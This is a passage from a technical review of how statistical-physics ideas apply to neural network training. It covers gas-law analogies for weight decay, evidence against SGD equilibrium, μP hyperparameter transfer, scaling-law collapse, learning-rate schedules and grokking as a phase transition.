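If weight decay is quadrupled at a fixed learning rate, the pressure quadruples. The balance makes $r^4$ proportional to $\eta/\lambda$, so $r^4$ falls to a quarter of its previous value and the volume, $r^2/2$, halves. The temperature has $r^2$ in its denominator, so it doubles. Pressure times volume also doubles, consistent with the law. In the less common set-up where the *effective* learning rate $\eta/r^2$ is fixed, the temperature stays the same and quadrupling the weight decay cuts the volume to a quarter, as when a gas is compressed at constant temperature.

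The weights resemble an ideal gas because their entropy depends on volume in the same way, and the energy of both systems is independent of volume. The surface area of a sphere in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^{d-1}$, so longer weight vectors have more microstates, and the entropy contains a term $(d-1)\ln r$. Up to a constant, this term equals $R\ln V$. The weights of a network interact strongly, but only through the direction of the weight vector. The outward push therefore comes entirely from entropy, and weight decay supplies the pressure that resists it. Here $R$ depends on the number of dimensions of the weight space, much as the corresponding factor for a gas depends on the number of molecules, so it is not a constant of nature.

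Sadrtdinov and colleagues prove that, with isotropic noise, training at a fixed learning rate and weight decay minimises $U - TS + pV$, where $U$ is the average loss and $S$ is the entropy of the weights. This is the Gibbs free energy, which physicists use instead of $U - TS$ when a system can change its volume under constant pressure.

### Testing the gas law on a real network

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a narrow version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs. The model had 43,692 weights, and each run lasted a million steps. The length of the weight vector closely matched the formula, except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large. In that case, the average gradient, which the differential equation neglects, also pushes the weights outwards. Sadrtdinov and colleagues treat this agreement mainly as a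 sanity check, because the length follows from the differential equation without any thermodynamics.

They put more weight on a Maxwell relation, one of the identities that link the derivatives of thermodynamic quantities:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln\lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

To estimate the entropy, the researchers saved 1,000 weight vectors from each run and measured the distances between nearest neighbours. After they smoothed the estimates, the two sides of the equation agreed to within about 3%. A thousand points are very few in 43,692 dimensions, so the entropy estimates themselves are unreliable. The researchers assume that the error is about the same at every setting and cancels when they take derivatives.

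This is a weaker test of equilibrium than it looks. Since $r$ is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, the term $(d-1)\ln r$ accounts for the entire right-hand side, and the entropy of the directions cancels if it depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. The agreement supports these two scaling rules, but any distribution of directions that depends only on $\eta\lambda$ would pass the test, Gibbs or not.

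The researchers acknowledge that the noise in the network was not isotropic. They instead make the weaker assumption that the total noise over all directions is the same everywhere. This is enough to preserve $pV = RT$, but the energy becomes an unknown function of the weights instead of the training loss, so they couldn't check whether training minimises the free energy in the network. They checked this only in a three-dimensional simulation with artificial isotropic noise.

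Even the total noise varied with the settings, mostly with $\eta\lambda$. At a weight decay of 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 lowered the temperature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest a correction like the one physicists use for real gases, whose molecules interact. They also chose a narrow network, partly because an over-parameterised one tends to converge on a minimum at low learning rates instead of fluctuating around it.

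### Uneven noise and circulating weights

The unknown energy function comes from an earlier paper that argued against equilibrium, Chaudhari and Soatto's *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017). They write the steady state of SGD as $e^{-\Phi/T}$, which holds by definition because they define $\Phi$ from whatever distribution SGD reaches. They then show that $\Phi$ equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic. When it isn't, the weights that SGD visits most often are generally not at the minima of the loss.

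They measured the noise in three small image classifiers and found it extremely uneven. The number of directions with appreciable noise was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so almost no random force acted on the weights in the other directions.

Uneven noise can also keep the weights moving systematically. In thermal equilibrium, every movement is as frequent as its reverse. This balance fails if the directions of strong noise are tilted relative to the directions of strong curvature. The distribution of the weights can still be steady, but the weights circulate within it. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the most likely paths are closed loops, assuming that the circulating part of the force neither concentrates nor dilutes the distribution.

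Their evidence for loops in practice is weaker. They trained a small network on handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the weights after each one. The weights' movements had slow components and stayed correlated far longer than in simple Brownian motion. But the movements had no sharp peaks at particular frequencies, and a system in equilibrium also fluctuates slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

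*How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (Feng and Tu, 2020) reports a more direct contradiction. Feng and Tu trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on handwritten digits until the loss was changing only slowly, then tracked the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten more epochs. For each principal direction of the weights' movement, they measured the variance and the flatness $F$, the width of the region in which the loss stays below $e \approx 2.7$ times its minimum.

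In equilibrium, weights spread further where the loss is flatter. For a bowl-shaped loss at constant temperature, the variance should be proportional to $F^2$. Feng and Tu found roughly

$$\text{variance} \propto F^{-4}$$

for several batch sizes and learning rates. If one direction is twice as flat as another, equilibrium predicts four times the variance, while this relation gives a sixteenth.

Feng and Tu's explanation is that each batch has its own loss landscape, with its minimum in a slightly different place. At every step, the weights move towards the current batch's minimum. This pull is weak in flat directions, so there is less noise and a lower effective temperature there. A simplified calculation of this effect gives an exponent of −2, which has the right sign but is far from −4.

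The calculation also assumes that the weights have had too little time to settle in each direction, so this network violated the condition of long training as well. But a short observation time cannot explain the result on its own, because isotropic noise would spread the weights equally in all directions if the shape of the bowl had not yet affected them.

*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation for linear networks, so the relation is not limited to the network that Feng and Tu used. It arises because the noise depends on the landscape, which is in tension with a finding by Chaudhari and Soatto. They measured nearly the same spectrum of noise strengths at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and concluded that the noise hardly depends on the weights. But the spectrum gives only the strength of the noise along its principal directions, and those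 directions could still rotate as the landscape changes.

### Laws without equilibrium

Training can still show some regularity when it is out of equilibrium. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) derive laws for SGD without assuming a Gibbs distribution, starting from the fact that SGD moves downhill in finite steps rather than continuously.

In the bowl $L = a\theta^2/2$, one step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta a$. Continuous sliding for the same time would multiply it by $e^{-\eta a}$, which is slightly larger. To make the continuous motion end at the same point, the curvature has to be about $a + \eta a^2/2$. This amounts to adding $\eta a^2\theta^2/4$ to the loss, and since the gradient is $a\theta$, the extra term is $\eta/4$ times the squared gradient. For a general network with weight decay $\gamma$, the effective loss is approximately

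$$L(\theta) + \gamma|\theta|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\big\langle |\nabla L_{\mathcal B}(\theta)|^2\big\rangle,$$

where the brackets average over batches. Ziyin and colleagues call the last term an effective entropy and its slope an *entropic force*. This is a different quantity from the entropy defined earlier, because it measures the size of the gradients and does not count microstates. They justify the name by the irreversibility of the steps.

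The force matters most where the ordinary loss is indifferent. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all those out of it leaves the output the same. The loss has no preference among these versions. But the gradients for the incoming weights halve and those for the outgoing weights double, so the extra term does change. Without weight decay, it is smallest when the average squared gradient is the same on both sides. The same argument applies to whole layers $i$ and $j$. At any minimum of the effective loss,

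$$\eta\big(\langle|g_i|^2\rangle - \langle|g_j|^2\rangle\big) = 4\gamma\big(|W_i|^2 - |W_j|^2\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for the weights $W_i$ of layer $i$. Ziyin and colleagues compare this to the equipartition theorem, which says that the energy of a gas in equilibrium spreads evenly over all the ways its molecules can move. With weight decay, equal gradients compete with equal weights.

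In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradients became more equal as the extra term fell, but their equality was not linked to the training loss. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients grew after the researchers lowered the learning rate. The effective loss explains this growth, because a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on large gradients. The growth would be surprising if training only minimised the training loss.

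Ziyin and colleagues also prove that the entropic force can make separately trained networks develop the same internal representations. In deep linear networks without weight decay, the hidden layers of two networks match perfectly at the minimum of the effective loss, up to rotation and scaling, even if their inputs have undergone different invertible linear transformations. The ordinary loss has infinitely many minima at which they don't match. Two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed digits behaved as the theorem predicts, but weight decay destroys the effect. Two large image transformers showed only partial agreement.

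These laws rely on exact symmetries and small learning rates. In one experiment, the loss surface became sharper late in training while the extra term rose, which the approximation above cannot explain. The theory predicts where training should settle but not the probability of any other setting of the weights, so it doesn't restore the Gibbs distribution.

### Does training find solutions in proportion to their volume?

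In a Gibbs distribution, all weight settings with the same loss are equally probable, so the chance of ending with a certain kind of solution is proportional to its volume in weight space. This could be roughly true even if training doesn't match equilibrium in detail. It would help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still work on new data, if the solutions that generalise take up most of the volume.

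Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that a network could learn from its training set. The first was the probability that SGD ends at $f$, which they estimated by training many times. The second was the Bayesian probability of $f$, which is the fraction that compute $f$ among randomly drawn weights that fit every training example. This is roughly $f$'s share of the Gardner volume, but with some regions of weight space counting for more than others. The ensemble here is a set of separately trained or separately drawn networks, whereas the ideal gas law concerns how one network fluctuates over time.

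The two probabilities correlated strongly for a range of standard networks and data sets. A tiny fraction of the functions had most of the probability under both methods, and these tended to be simple and to generalise well. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main reason why trained networks tend to compute such functions.

This is compatible with all the evidence against equilibrium. Functions can differ in volume by many powers of ten. If one function has $10^{20}$ times the volume of another, SGD could favour the smaller one a thousandfold and still almost never find it. A correlation across such a range is a weak test for deviations of a factor of two or ten. Mingard and colleagues describe second-order differences of this kind between the optimisers and the Bayesian prediction.

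More recently, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured volume directly in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They treat each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy. Their macrostates are combinations of training loss and test performance. Randomly chosen weights hardly ever have a low loss, so the researchers use the Wang–Landau method instead of plain random sampling. This method simulates a walk through weight space, keeps a running tally of the macrostates visited, and makes the walk less likely to return to those it has visited often. Once the walk visits all macrostates about equally often, the tally gives their relative entropies. The researchers confine the weights to a fixed range because the total volume would otherwise be infinite.

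They then compared the typical weights at each training loss with the average of 40 to 200 SGD runs at the same loss:

| Task | Trainable parameters | Training examples | Typical weights compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals of coloured points | 116 in the smallest network | 40 | Much higher test accuracy |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Lower test error |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | About 76% accuracy against 68%, at a training loss of 0.04 |
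| Electronic properties of polymers | 38,501, on top of a frozen language model | About 450 | Slightly lower or similar test error |

For these tasks, most of the volume at low training loss belongs to networks that generalise well, which supports the volume explanation. But SGD performed somewhat worse than the typical weights, even with a tuned learning rate and batch size, so it does not find solutions exactly in proportion to their volume.

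The gap depends on the size of the network. On another spiral task with 250 training examples, Yang and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 neurons, raising the number of parameters from 1,051 to just over a million. As the network grew, the advantage of typical weights shrank and then disappeared. But they compared typical weights with those found by Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, because plain SGD performed much worse. The result therefore doesn't show that plain SGD samples by volume in large networks. The data sets are also tiny by modern standards, and the million-parameter network had only two inputs.

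Another experiment suggests why SGD fell short of the typical weights' 76% test accuracy. Yang and colleagues simulated the digit network as a physical system at a constant low temperature, with the training loss as its energy. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%. Part of the rise came from a falling training loss, so they also compared accuracy only at moments when the loss was between 0.040 and 0.041. Accuracy still increased with time, as expected if the weights were drifting into the larger, better-generalising part of the volume. This network seems to have an equilibrium, but ordinary training stops before reaching it.

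## Which large-scale regularities have predicted the results of real training runs?

Training rarely reaches thermal equilibrium, but researchers can predict some of its results without knowing the distribution of the weights. A formula with a few free constants can fit almost any smooth curve afterwards, so only predictions made before the result is known count as evidence. Researchers have most clearly succeeded in predicting whether a deep network can be trained at all, which learning rate suits a large model, and how its loss falls during training, but these methods don't predict what the finished model will write.

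### Signals in very wide networks

Before training, the weights are random numbers. A neuron with $N$ inputs $y_j$ computes the sum

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\,y_j + b_i,$$

where the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and the offsets have variance $\sigma_b^2$. By the central limit theorem, a sum of so many independent terms is close to Gaussian, and dividing by $N$ gives it the same variance at any width. In a wide layer this variance, $q$, is also nearly the same for every random draw of the weights, and each layer's value follows from the one before:

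$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\big\langle \phi(\sqrt{q_l}\,z)^2\big\rangle + \sigma_b^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the neuron's nonlinear function and the brackets denote an average over a standard Gaussian $z$. The ensemble is the set of random initialisations, before any training.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, use this kind of calculation to follow two inputs through the layers. If the inputs are nearly identical, each layer multiplies the small gap between their correlation and 1 by

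$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\big\langle \phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big\rangle,$$

where $q^*$ is the value at which $q$ settles. If $\chi$ is below 1, differences die out and a deep network ends up treating all inputs alike. This is the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, small differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated, which is the chaotic phase. Gradients travel backwards through the same layers, and their mean square also changes by a factor of $\chi$ per layer. At $\chi = 0.9$, a hundred layers reduce it to about 0.003% of its original value.

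In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs shrinks as $e^{-l/\xi}$ after $l$ layers, where the depth scale is $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$. The depth scale is about 9.5 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and 100 layers at $\chi = 0.99$, and it grows without limit as $\chi$ approaches 1, the boundary called the *edge of chaos*. Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much larger than $\xi$.

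They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, where 1/400 of the original difference remains. The factor of 6 comes from the results rather than the theory, but the same curve marked the limit for both data sets, several training times and two optimisers.

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, allowed a sharper test of the theory. Different neurons are switched off for two copies of the same input, so the copies drift apart. This removes the ordered phase and its boundary, and $\xi$ stays finite for any choice of weights. The theory therefore predicts a maximum trainable depth. In the experiments, switching off 1% of the neurons limited training to roughly 100 layers.

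The calculation predicts *trainability*, the ability to fit the training data. Successful networks reached 100% accuracy on both training sets, but on new images they scored 98% for the digits and 55% for the photographs. The calculation assumes fully connected layers and bounded neuron outputs, so it doesn't cover the common ReLU activation. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability.

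### What the fixed-kernel limit leaves out

Infinite width can simplify training as well as initialisation. With enough weights, each one needs to change only slightly to alter the output, so the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. Its predictions then depend on a fixed *kernel*, a measure of similarity between inputs that is set by the untrained network. Huang and Deng credit this limit with sharp predictions about optimisation and generalisation in wide networks, but the hidden layers hardly change during training in this limit.

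That excludes *feature learning*, in which hidden layers learn to represent useful properties of the data. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) shows the effect on word vectors. In the fixed-kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states remain essentially random after training. In a different infinite-width limit, the vectors for cities and states separate into two groups, and finite networks approach this result as they get wider.

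Yang and Hu study networks whose initial weights and learning rates scale as powers of the width. They prove that every such scaling that is stable and lets the network learn leads, at infinite width, to either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers training runs whose number of steps does not grow with width. The usual scaling leads to a fixed kernel when the learning rate is low enough to keep it stable, so real networks that use it learn features only because their width is finite.

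### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Yang and Hu's alternative is the *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without making the output blow up. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the problem with a network that has one input $x$, $n$ hidden neurons and the output $f = (V\cdot U)\,x$. Under the usual scaling, the entries of $U$ have variance 1 and those of $V$ have variance $1/n$. One training step at a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The new output contains

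$$\theta\,(U\cdot U)\,x \approx \theta\,n\,x,$$

so the wider the network, the more violent its first step. Lowering the learning rate everywhere to $1/n$ prevents this, but then $U$ barely moves.

μP instead uses a learning rate of $n$ for $U$ and $1/n$ for $V$, and starts the entries of $V$ at a variance of $1/n^2$. The main changes to the output become

$$\theta\,\frac{U\cdot U}{n}\,x + \theta\,n\,(V\cdot V)\,x \approx \theta x + \theta x.$$

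Both layers now contribute equally at any width. For Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, the rule keeps the input layer's learning rate constant and makes the others inversely proportional to width. A model 32 times as wide uses 1/32 of the learning rate in its hidden layers.

Under μP, training has a sensible infinite-width limit, so the best settings should approach fixed values as the width grows. Researchers can then find these settings on a small model and copy them to a large one, which is called *hyperparameter transfer*. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten under the usual scaling but stayed the same under μP.

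In the largest test, the researchers tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. Because nobody had tuned the large model directly, this was a real prediction, but the test shows only that the copied settings were better than the published ones, not that they were the best possible.

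*Tensor Programs V* predicts which settings give the lowest training loss. It warns that regularisation settings, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer across model sizes. Its only evidence for transfer across depth comes from experiments on transformers.

Later theory addressed depth. In most deep networks, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and multiplying each output by $L^{-\alpha}$ can keep the total from growing with the number of blocks $L$. If the blocks' outputs are independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt{L}$, so $\alpha = 1/2$ is enough at the start of training. *Don't be lazy* (2025) argues for $\alpha = 1$, in a scheme called CompleteP, so that every layer also keeps learning features as the network gets deeper. However, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that, after some changes to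 the scheme, learning rates transferred for every $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1.

Two 2026 papers extend the method to other architectures and optimisers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* derives a rule for scaling the learning rate with depth that covers convolutional networks as well as transformers. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* adapts CompleteP to a family of optimisers that the original derivation does not cover, because their updates have a different structure from those of SGD or Adam.

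*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) raises a more serious challenge to the explanation of why transfer works. μP assumes that updates and activations stay aligned, as in the example above, where the update to $V$ points along $U$ and so all $n$ terms of $U\cdot U$ have the same sign. The paper reports that this assumption fails in practice. If the alignment weakens, the sums grow more slowly with width and μP makes the updates of wide models too small.

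Weight decay compensates for this. In its standard form, it shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it weakens whenever μP lowers the learning rate $\eta$. An "independent" version keeps the fraction the same at every width. In language models of up to a billion parameters, learning rates transferred well only with the independent version. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites findings that μP's benefit appears mainly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted. The infinite-width theory thus led to a successful method, but its derivation explains only part of that success.

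### Scaling laws as equations of state

An equation of state, such as the ideal gas law, links a few measured properties of a material. *Scaling laws* do this for training. They relate a model's loss to the number of its parameters $p$ and the number of tokens $t$ it has trained on. A common form, in suitable units, is

$$L(t,p) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. Researchers fit the constants to small runs and extrapolate to larger ones.

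Unlike μP, these laws began as empirical fits, and Huang and Deng describe their mechanism as still under investigation. Two recent theories derive parts of them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts how loss falls with the amount of data from how fast the correlation between tokens in the text fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no free parameters, and its exponents closely match those measured in GPT-2 training runs.

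*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* instead traces the slow fall of loss during training to the functions that turn token scores into probabilities and then into a loss. The excess loss falls as a power of training time with an exponent of one third, so halving it takes eight times as much training. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis and toy models, so it is weaker than a match with real language models would be.

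Scaling laws usually concern the final loss. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the whole loss curve. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters on synthetic images and chess games, each for the length that minimizes loss for its computing budget. They subtracted $L_0$ from each loss curve, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction $x$ of training completed. The curves for all sizes coincided.

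The scaling law explains this *collapse*. Training takes about $6tp$ arithmetic operations, and minimising the loss at a fixed budget gives

$$\mu\,t^{-\mu} = \nu\,p^{-\nu}.$$

The two reducible terms therefore keep the same ratio, $r = \nu/\mu$, at every model size. With this ratio, $p$ cancels from the normalised curve:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}.$$

If both exponents were 0.5, for example, every model would have 1.5 times its final excess loss a quarter of the way through training.

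Collapse is sensitive to mistakes in scaling. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at all widths instead of μP, the curves separated even where the final losses were nearly identical. Collapse was tighter when the learning rate declined to zero, as it usually does in practice. Near the end of training, the curves for different model sizes then differed by less than the curves for one model trained with different random seeds.

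A declining learning rate also changes the shape of the loss curves, so the simple power laws no longer fit. Qiu and colleagues explain this by modeling training as noisy steps on a bowl-shaped loss, as in the Langevin equation. In this model, the noise raises the loss by about a quarter of the learning rate times the total gradient variance. With a fitted constant of 0.21 in place of 1/4, this correction reproduced the curves for many schedules, model sizes and training lengths. The correction uses the gradient variance measured under the new schedule, so it isn't a complete forecast. But the ratio of that variance to the excess loss hardly depends on model size, so researchers could measure the ratio in a small run and use it for a large one.

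### Collapse in larger language models

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that collapse requires three things to match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the fraction of training over which the optimiser averages its updates. The last of these depends on weight decay and equals

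$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

for $T$ training steps. The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse, because the family varied both the tokens per parameter and $\tau$.

Bergsma and colleagues also fitted a formula to models with 111 million parameters, and its predictions closely matched the loss curves of a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took about 1,000 times as much computation to train. They used such curves to choose the weight decay for larger models from incomplete runs. Their choice was nearly optimal after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for the 3.3-billion-parameter one. Picking the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

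The common curve also helped the researchers find a software fault. In one run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the loss began to depart from a smaller model's curve about 60% of the way through training, but it did not visibly rise until after 90%. The timing of the departure led them to a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier point, the loss followed the expected curve.

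Agreement was imperfect at 234 tokens per parameter, where the larger models' training loss fell below the common curve late in training, although their loss on held-out text still followed it. Even a correct loss forecast is not enough to predict a model's behavior, because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow and two models with equal loss can behave differently.

### Learning rates and "neural thermodynamic laws"

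The part of the loss that comes from noise is also the basis of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They picture the loss surface as a river valley. Across the valley the walls are steep, and the weights quickly settle into random motion around the bottom. Along the river the slope is gentle, and the weights make slow progress. With one coordinate for each direction, the loss is

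$$L(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(y)\,x^2.$$

Across the valley, the loss is the same noisy bowl as before, so SGD's random motion adds an average of $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. The steepness $a$ cancels out. Liu and colleagues compare this to the equipartition theorem, with the learning rate as the temperature. Like the Gibbs distribution for SGD, this result depends on the noise being isotropic.

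A high learning rate speeds up progress along the river but leaves more random motion, so it makes sense to keep the rate high for most of training and lower it at the end. To find the fastest way to remove the motion, Liu and colleagues choose the learning rate at each step that makes the next variance $v$ as small as possible. The inverse variance then grows by a constant amount,

$$\frac{1}{v_{k+1}} = \frac{1}{v_k} + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2},$$

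and the best schedule is approximately

$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta/2}{1 + k/k_h}, \qquad k_h = \frac{2}{a\eta}.$$

The learning rate should halve immediately and then fall in proportion to $1/k$. A simulation with 10,000 equally steep directions confirmed both the halving and the value of $k_h$.

Liu and colleagues tested the link between loss and learning rate on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 9,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to a different final value $\eta_{\min}$ in each run over another 1,000 steps. At the higher final rates, the validation loss followed a straight line,

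$$L \approx 3.145 + 110\,\eta_{\min},$$

as the theory predicts. At low rates the line failed, and the lowest loss occurred near $\eta_{\min} = 5\times10^{-5}$ rather than at zero. Liu and colleagues explain that the learning rate had fallen too fast for the random motion to keep up. The theory predicted the straight line but not its slope, which they used to estimate that about 5 million directions are steep.

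They also compared runs with different learning rates but the same final rate and the same sum of learning rates over all steps. The validation losses nearly matched, so the random motion hardly affected progress along the river in this early phase of training.

The evidence for the $1/k$ schedule in language models is less direct. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which schedules of a similar shape beat the usual ones, and another in which ending with a learning rate above zero helped. But Bergsma and colleagues lower the learning rate linearly to zero for Celerity, and some of them argued in an earlier paper that this works best for language models. The derivation cannot settle the disagreement because it ignores momentum and weight decay and assumes equal steepness.

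### Judging a model from its weight matrices

The physicist Charles Martin and the statistician Michael Mahoney have tried to judge trained models without any data or loss curve. They compute the eigenvalues of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ for each layer's weight matrix $W$, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. If $W$ is a large matrix of independent random numbers, these eigenvalues follow a known distribution with a sharp upper edge. In well-trained networks, the distribution often has a long tail instead, and its density falls roughly as a power of the eigenvalue. Martin and Mahoney use the exponent of that power law to measure a model's quality, and smaller exponents usually indicate a better model.

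In 2021, Martin and Mahoney applied this measure to hundreds of published models with Tongsu Peng. Within a series of similarly designed models, it tracked test accuracy better than measures based on the size of the weights, and it helped to separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones. But the accuracies were already public, so the study tested for correlation rather than forecasting the results of new training runs. In a later analysis of models from a public contest, Martin and Mahoney found that the exponent worked well among networks of equal depth but could fail when they pooled networks of different depths.

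SETOL, a "semi-empirical theory of learning" that Martin and Christopher Hinrichs published in 2025, is meant to explain why the exponent carries this information. It extends the teacher-student calculation from vectors to whole weight matrices and derives a second condition that the eigenvalues of an ideal layer should satisfy. Martin and Hinrichs checked the theory's assumptions on a three-layer network and found good agreement. For large pretrained models, they showed that the exponent and the second condition tend to agree, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new model's performance.

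## When is a sudden change in learning a phase transition?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly, either during training or between one model size and the next. Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions. A steep curve from a single system doesn't justify the name, because a chain of spins also goes quickly from disorder to order without a phase transition. With a real transition, researchers can predict where the change will happen in a larger system and how sharp it will be, which they can't do from a steep curve alone.

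### Four tests

Physicists ask four things of such a claim, and the same questions apply to stages of training, activations and generated text.

1. Is there a stated control parameter, with everything else held fixed?
2. Is there an order parameter other than the score that needs explaining? A jump in test accuracy does not explain itself.
3. Does the change take up a narrower range of the control parameter as the system grows?
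4. If the transition is supposed to be first-order, do two distinct states coexist at the threshold, with a barrier between them?

The Curie–Weiss model of a magnet has both continuous and first-order transitions. The transition at $T = 1$ is continuous, or second-order, because the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump as the magnet cools. Below $T = 1$, reversing a weak outside field causes a first-order transition, because the state with the opposite magnetisation then has the lower free energy. At $T = 0.9$, for example, the equilibrium magnetisation jumps from −0.53 to +0.53.

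Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give the general form. In a system of size $d$, the probability of an order parameter $\Phi$ is roughly

$$P(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,s(\Phi)},$$

and a first-order transition happens when two separate minima of $s$ become equally deep. The values between them form the barrier. In the magnet at $T = 0.9$ without a field, zero magnetisation is a few thousand times less likely than either state if there are 1,000 spins, and about 10³⁵ times less likely if there are 10,000. A large system can therefore stay in the worse state for a very long time after the threshold has passed.

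### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo a prime number $p$, where numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching $p$. If $p$ is 67, then 60 + 10 = 3. They held back part of the table of answers for testing. The network soon got nearly all the training examples right but nearly all the test examples wrong. Much later in training, with the same data and settings, its accuracy on the test examples rose sharply to almost 100%. The researchers named this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

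Neel Nanda and colleagues took a similar network apart in 2023. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and to add numbers with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b.$$

Angles wrap around, so this method gives the remainder automatically. Nanda and colleagues then measured the mechanism's development throughout training. It grew gradually while test accuracy was still low, and accuracy jumped when the network lost the answers it had memorised. The sudden rise in accuracy during training is therefore poor evidence of an equally sudden change inside the network.

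### A first-order transition in two-layer networks

Rubin and colleagues derived a phase transition for networks simple enough to solve. In their first model, a teacher labels random inputs of $d$ numbers. Each label is the sum of a linear term and a smaller cubic term in the input's component along one direction $w^*$. A student with $N$ hidden neurons learns from $n$ examples by Langevin dynamics, with equally strong noise in every direction, until it reaches equilibrium. The student's weights therefore follow the Gibbs distribution by design, unlike in ordinary training.

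The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi = w \cdot w^*$ between a neuron's input weights and the teacher's direction. The experimenter can vary the noise, the amount of data or the width, which enter the theory through one combination,

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise strength and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights. When $u$ is small, $s(\Phi)$ has one minimum, at zero. For the teacher in the experiments, two more minima near $\Phi = \pm 1$ become equally deep at $u \approx 30.2$.

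Beyond this point the three minima stay equally deep for a while, and some neurons align with the teacher while the others do not. Each neuron that aligns reduces the remaining error, so the rest are driven less strongly to align. Rubin and colleagues compare this *mixed phase* to water vapour in a shrinking container. As droplets form, the pressure drops, which keeps the remaining vapour from condensing all at once.

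To test the theory, they trained an ensemble of 200 networks, starting with 700 neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. They then increased all three together in the proportions that keep $u$ unchanged. The larger the networks, the more abruptly they began to learn the cubic term as the noise fell below $\sigma^2 \approx 0.18$. With the starting values, the formula gives $u = 30.2$ at this noise level, so the change happened at the predicted point. The distribution of neuron overlaps also closely matched the prediction up to the transition.

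The second model learns modular addition. Its order parameter is the strength of a single frequency in a neuron's weights, much like the waves that Nanda and colleagues found. With $p = 401$, the equations give a mixed phase in which the error falls by 30% as $\sigma^2$ falls from about 0.227 to about 0.175.

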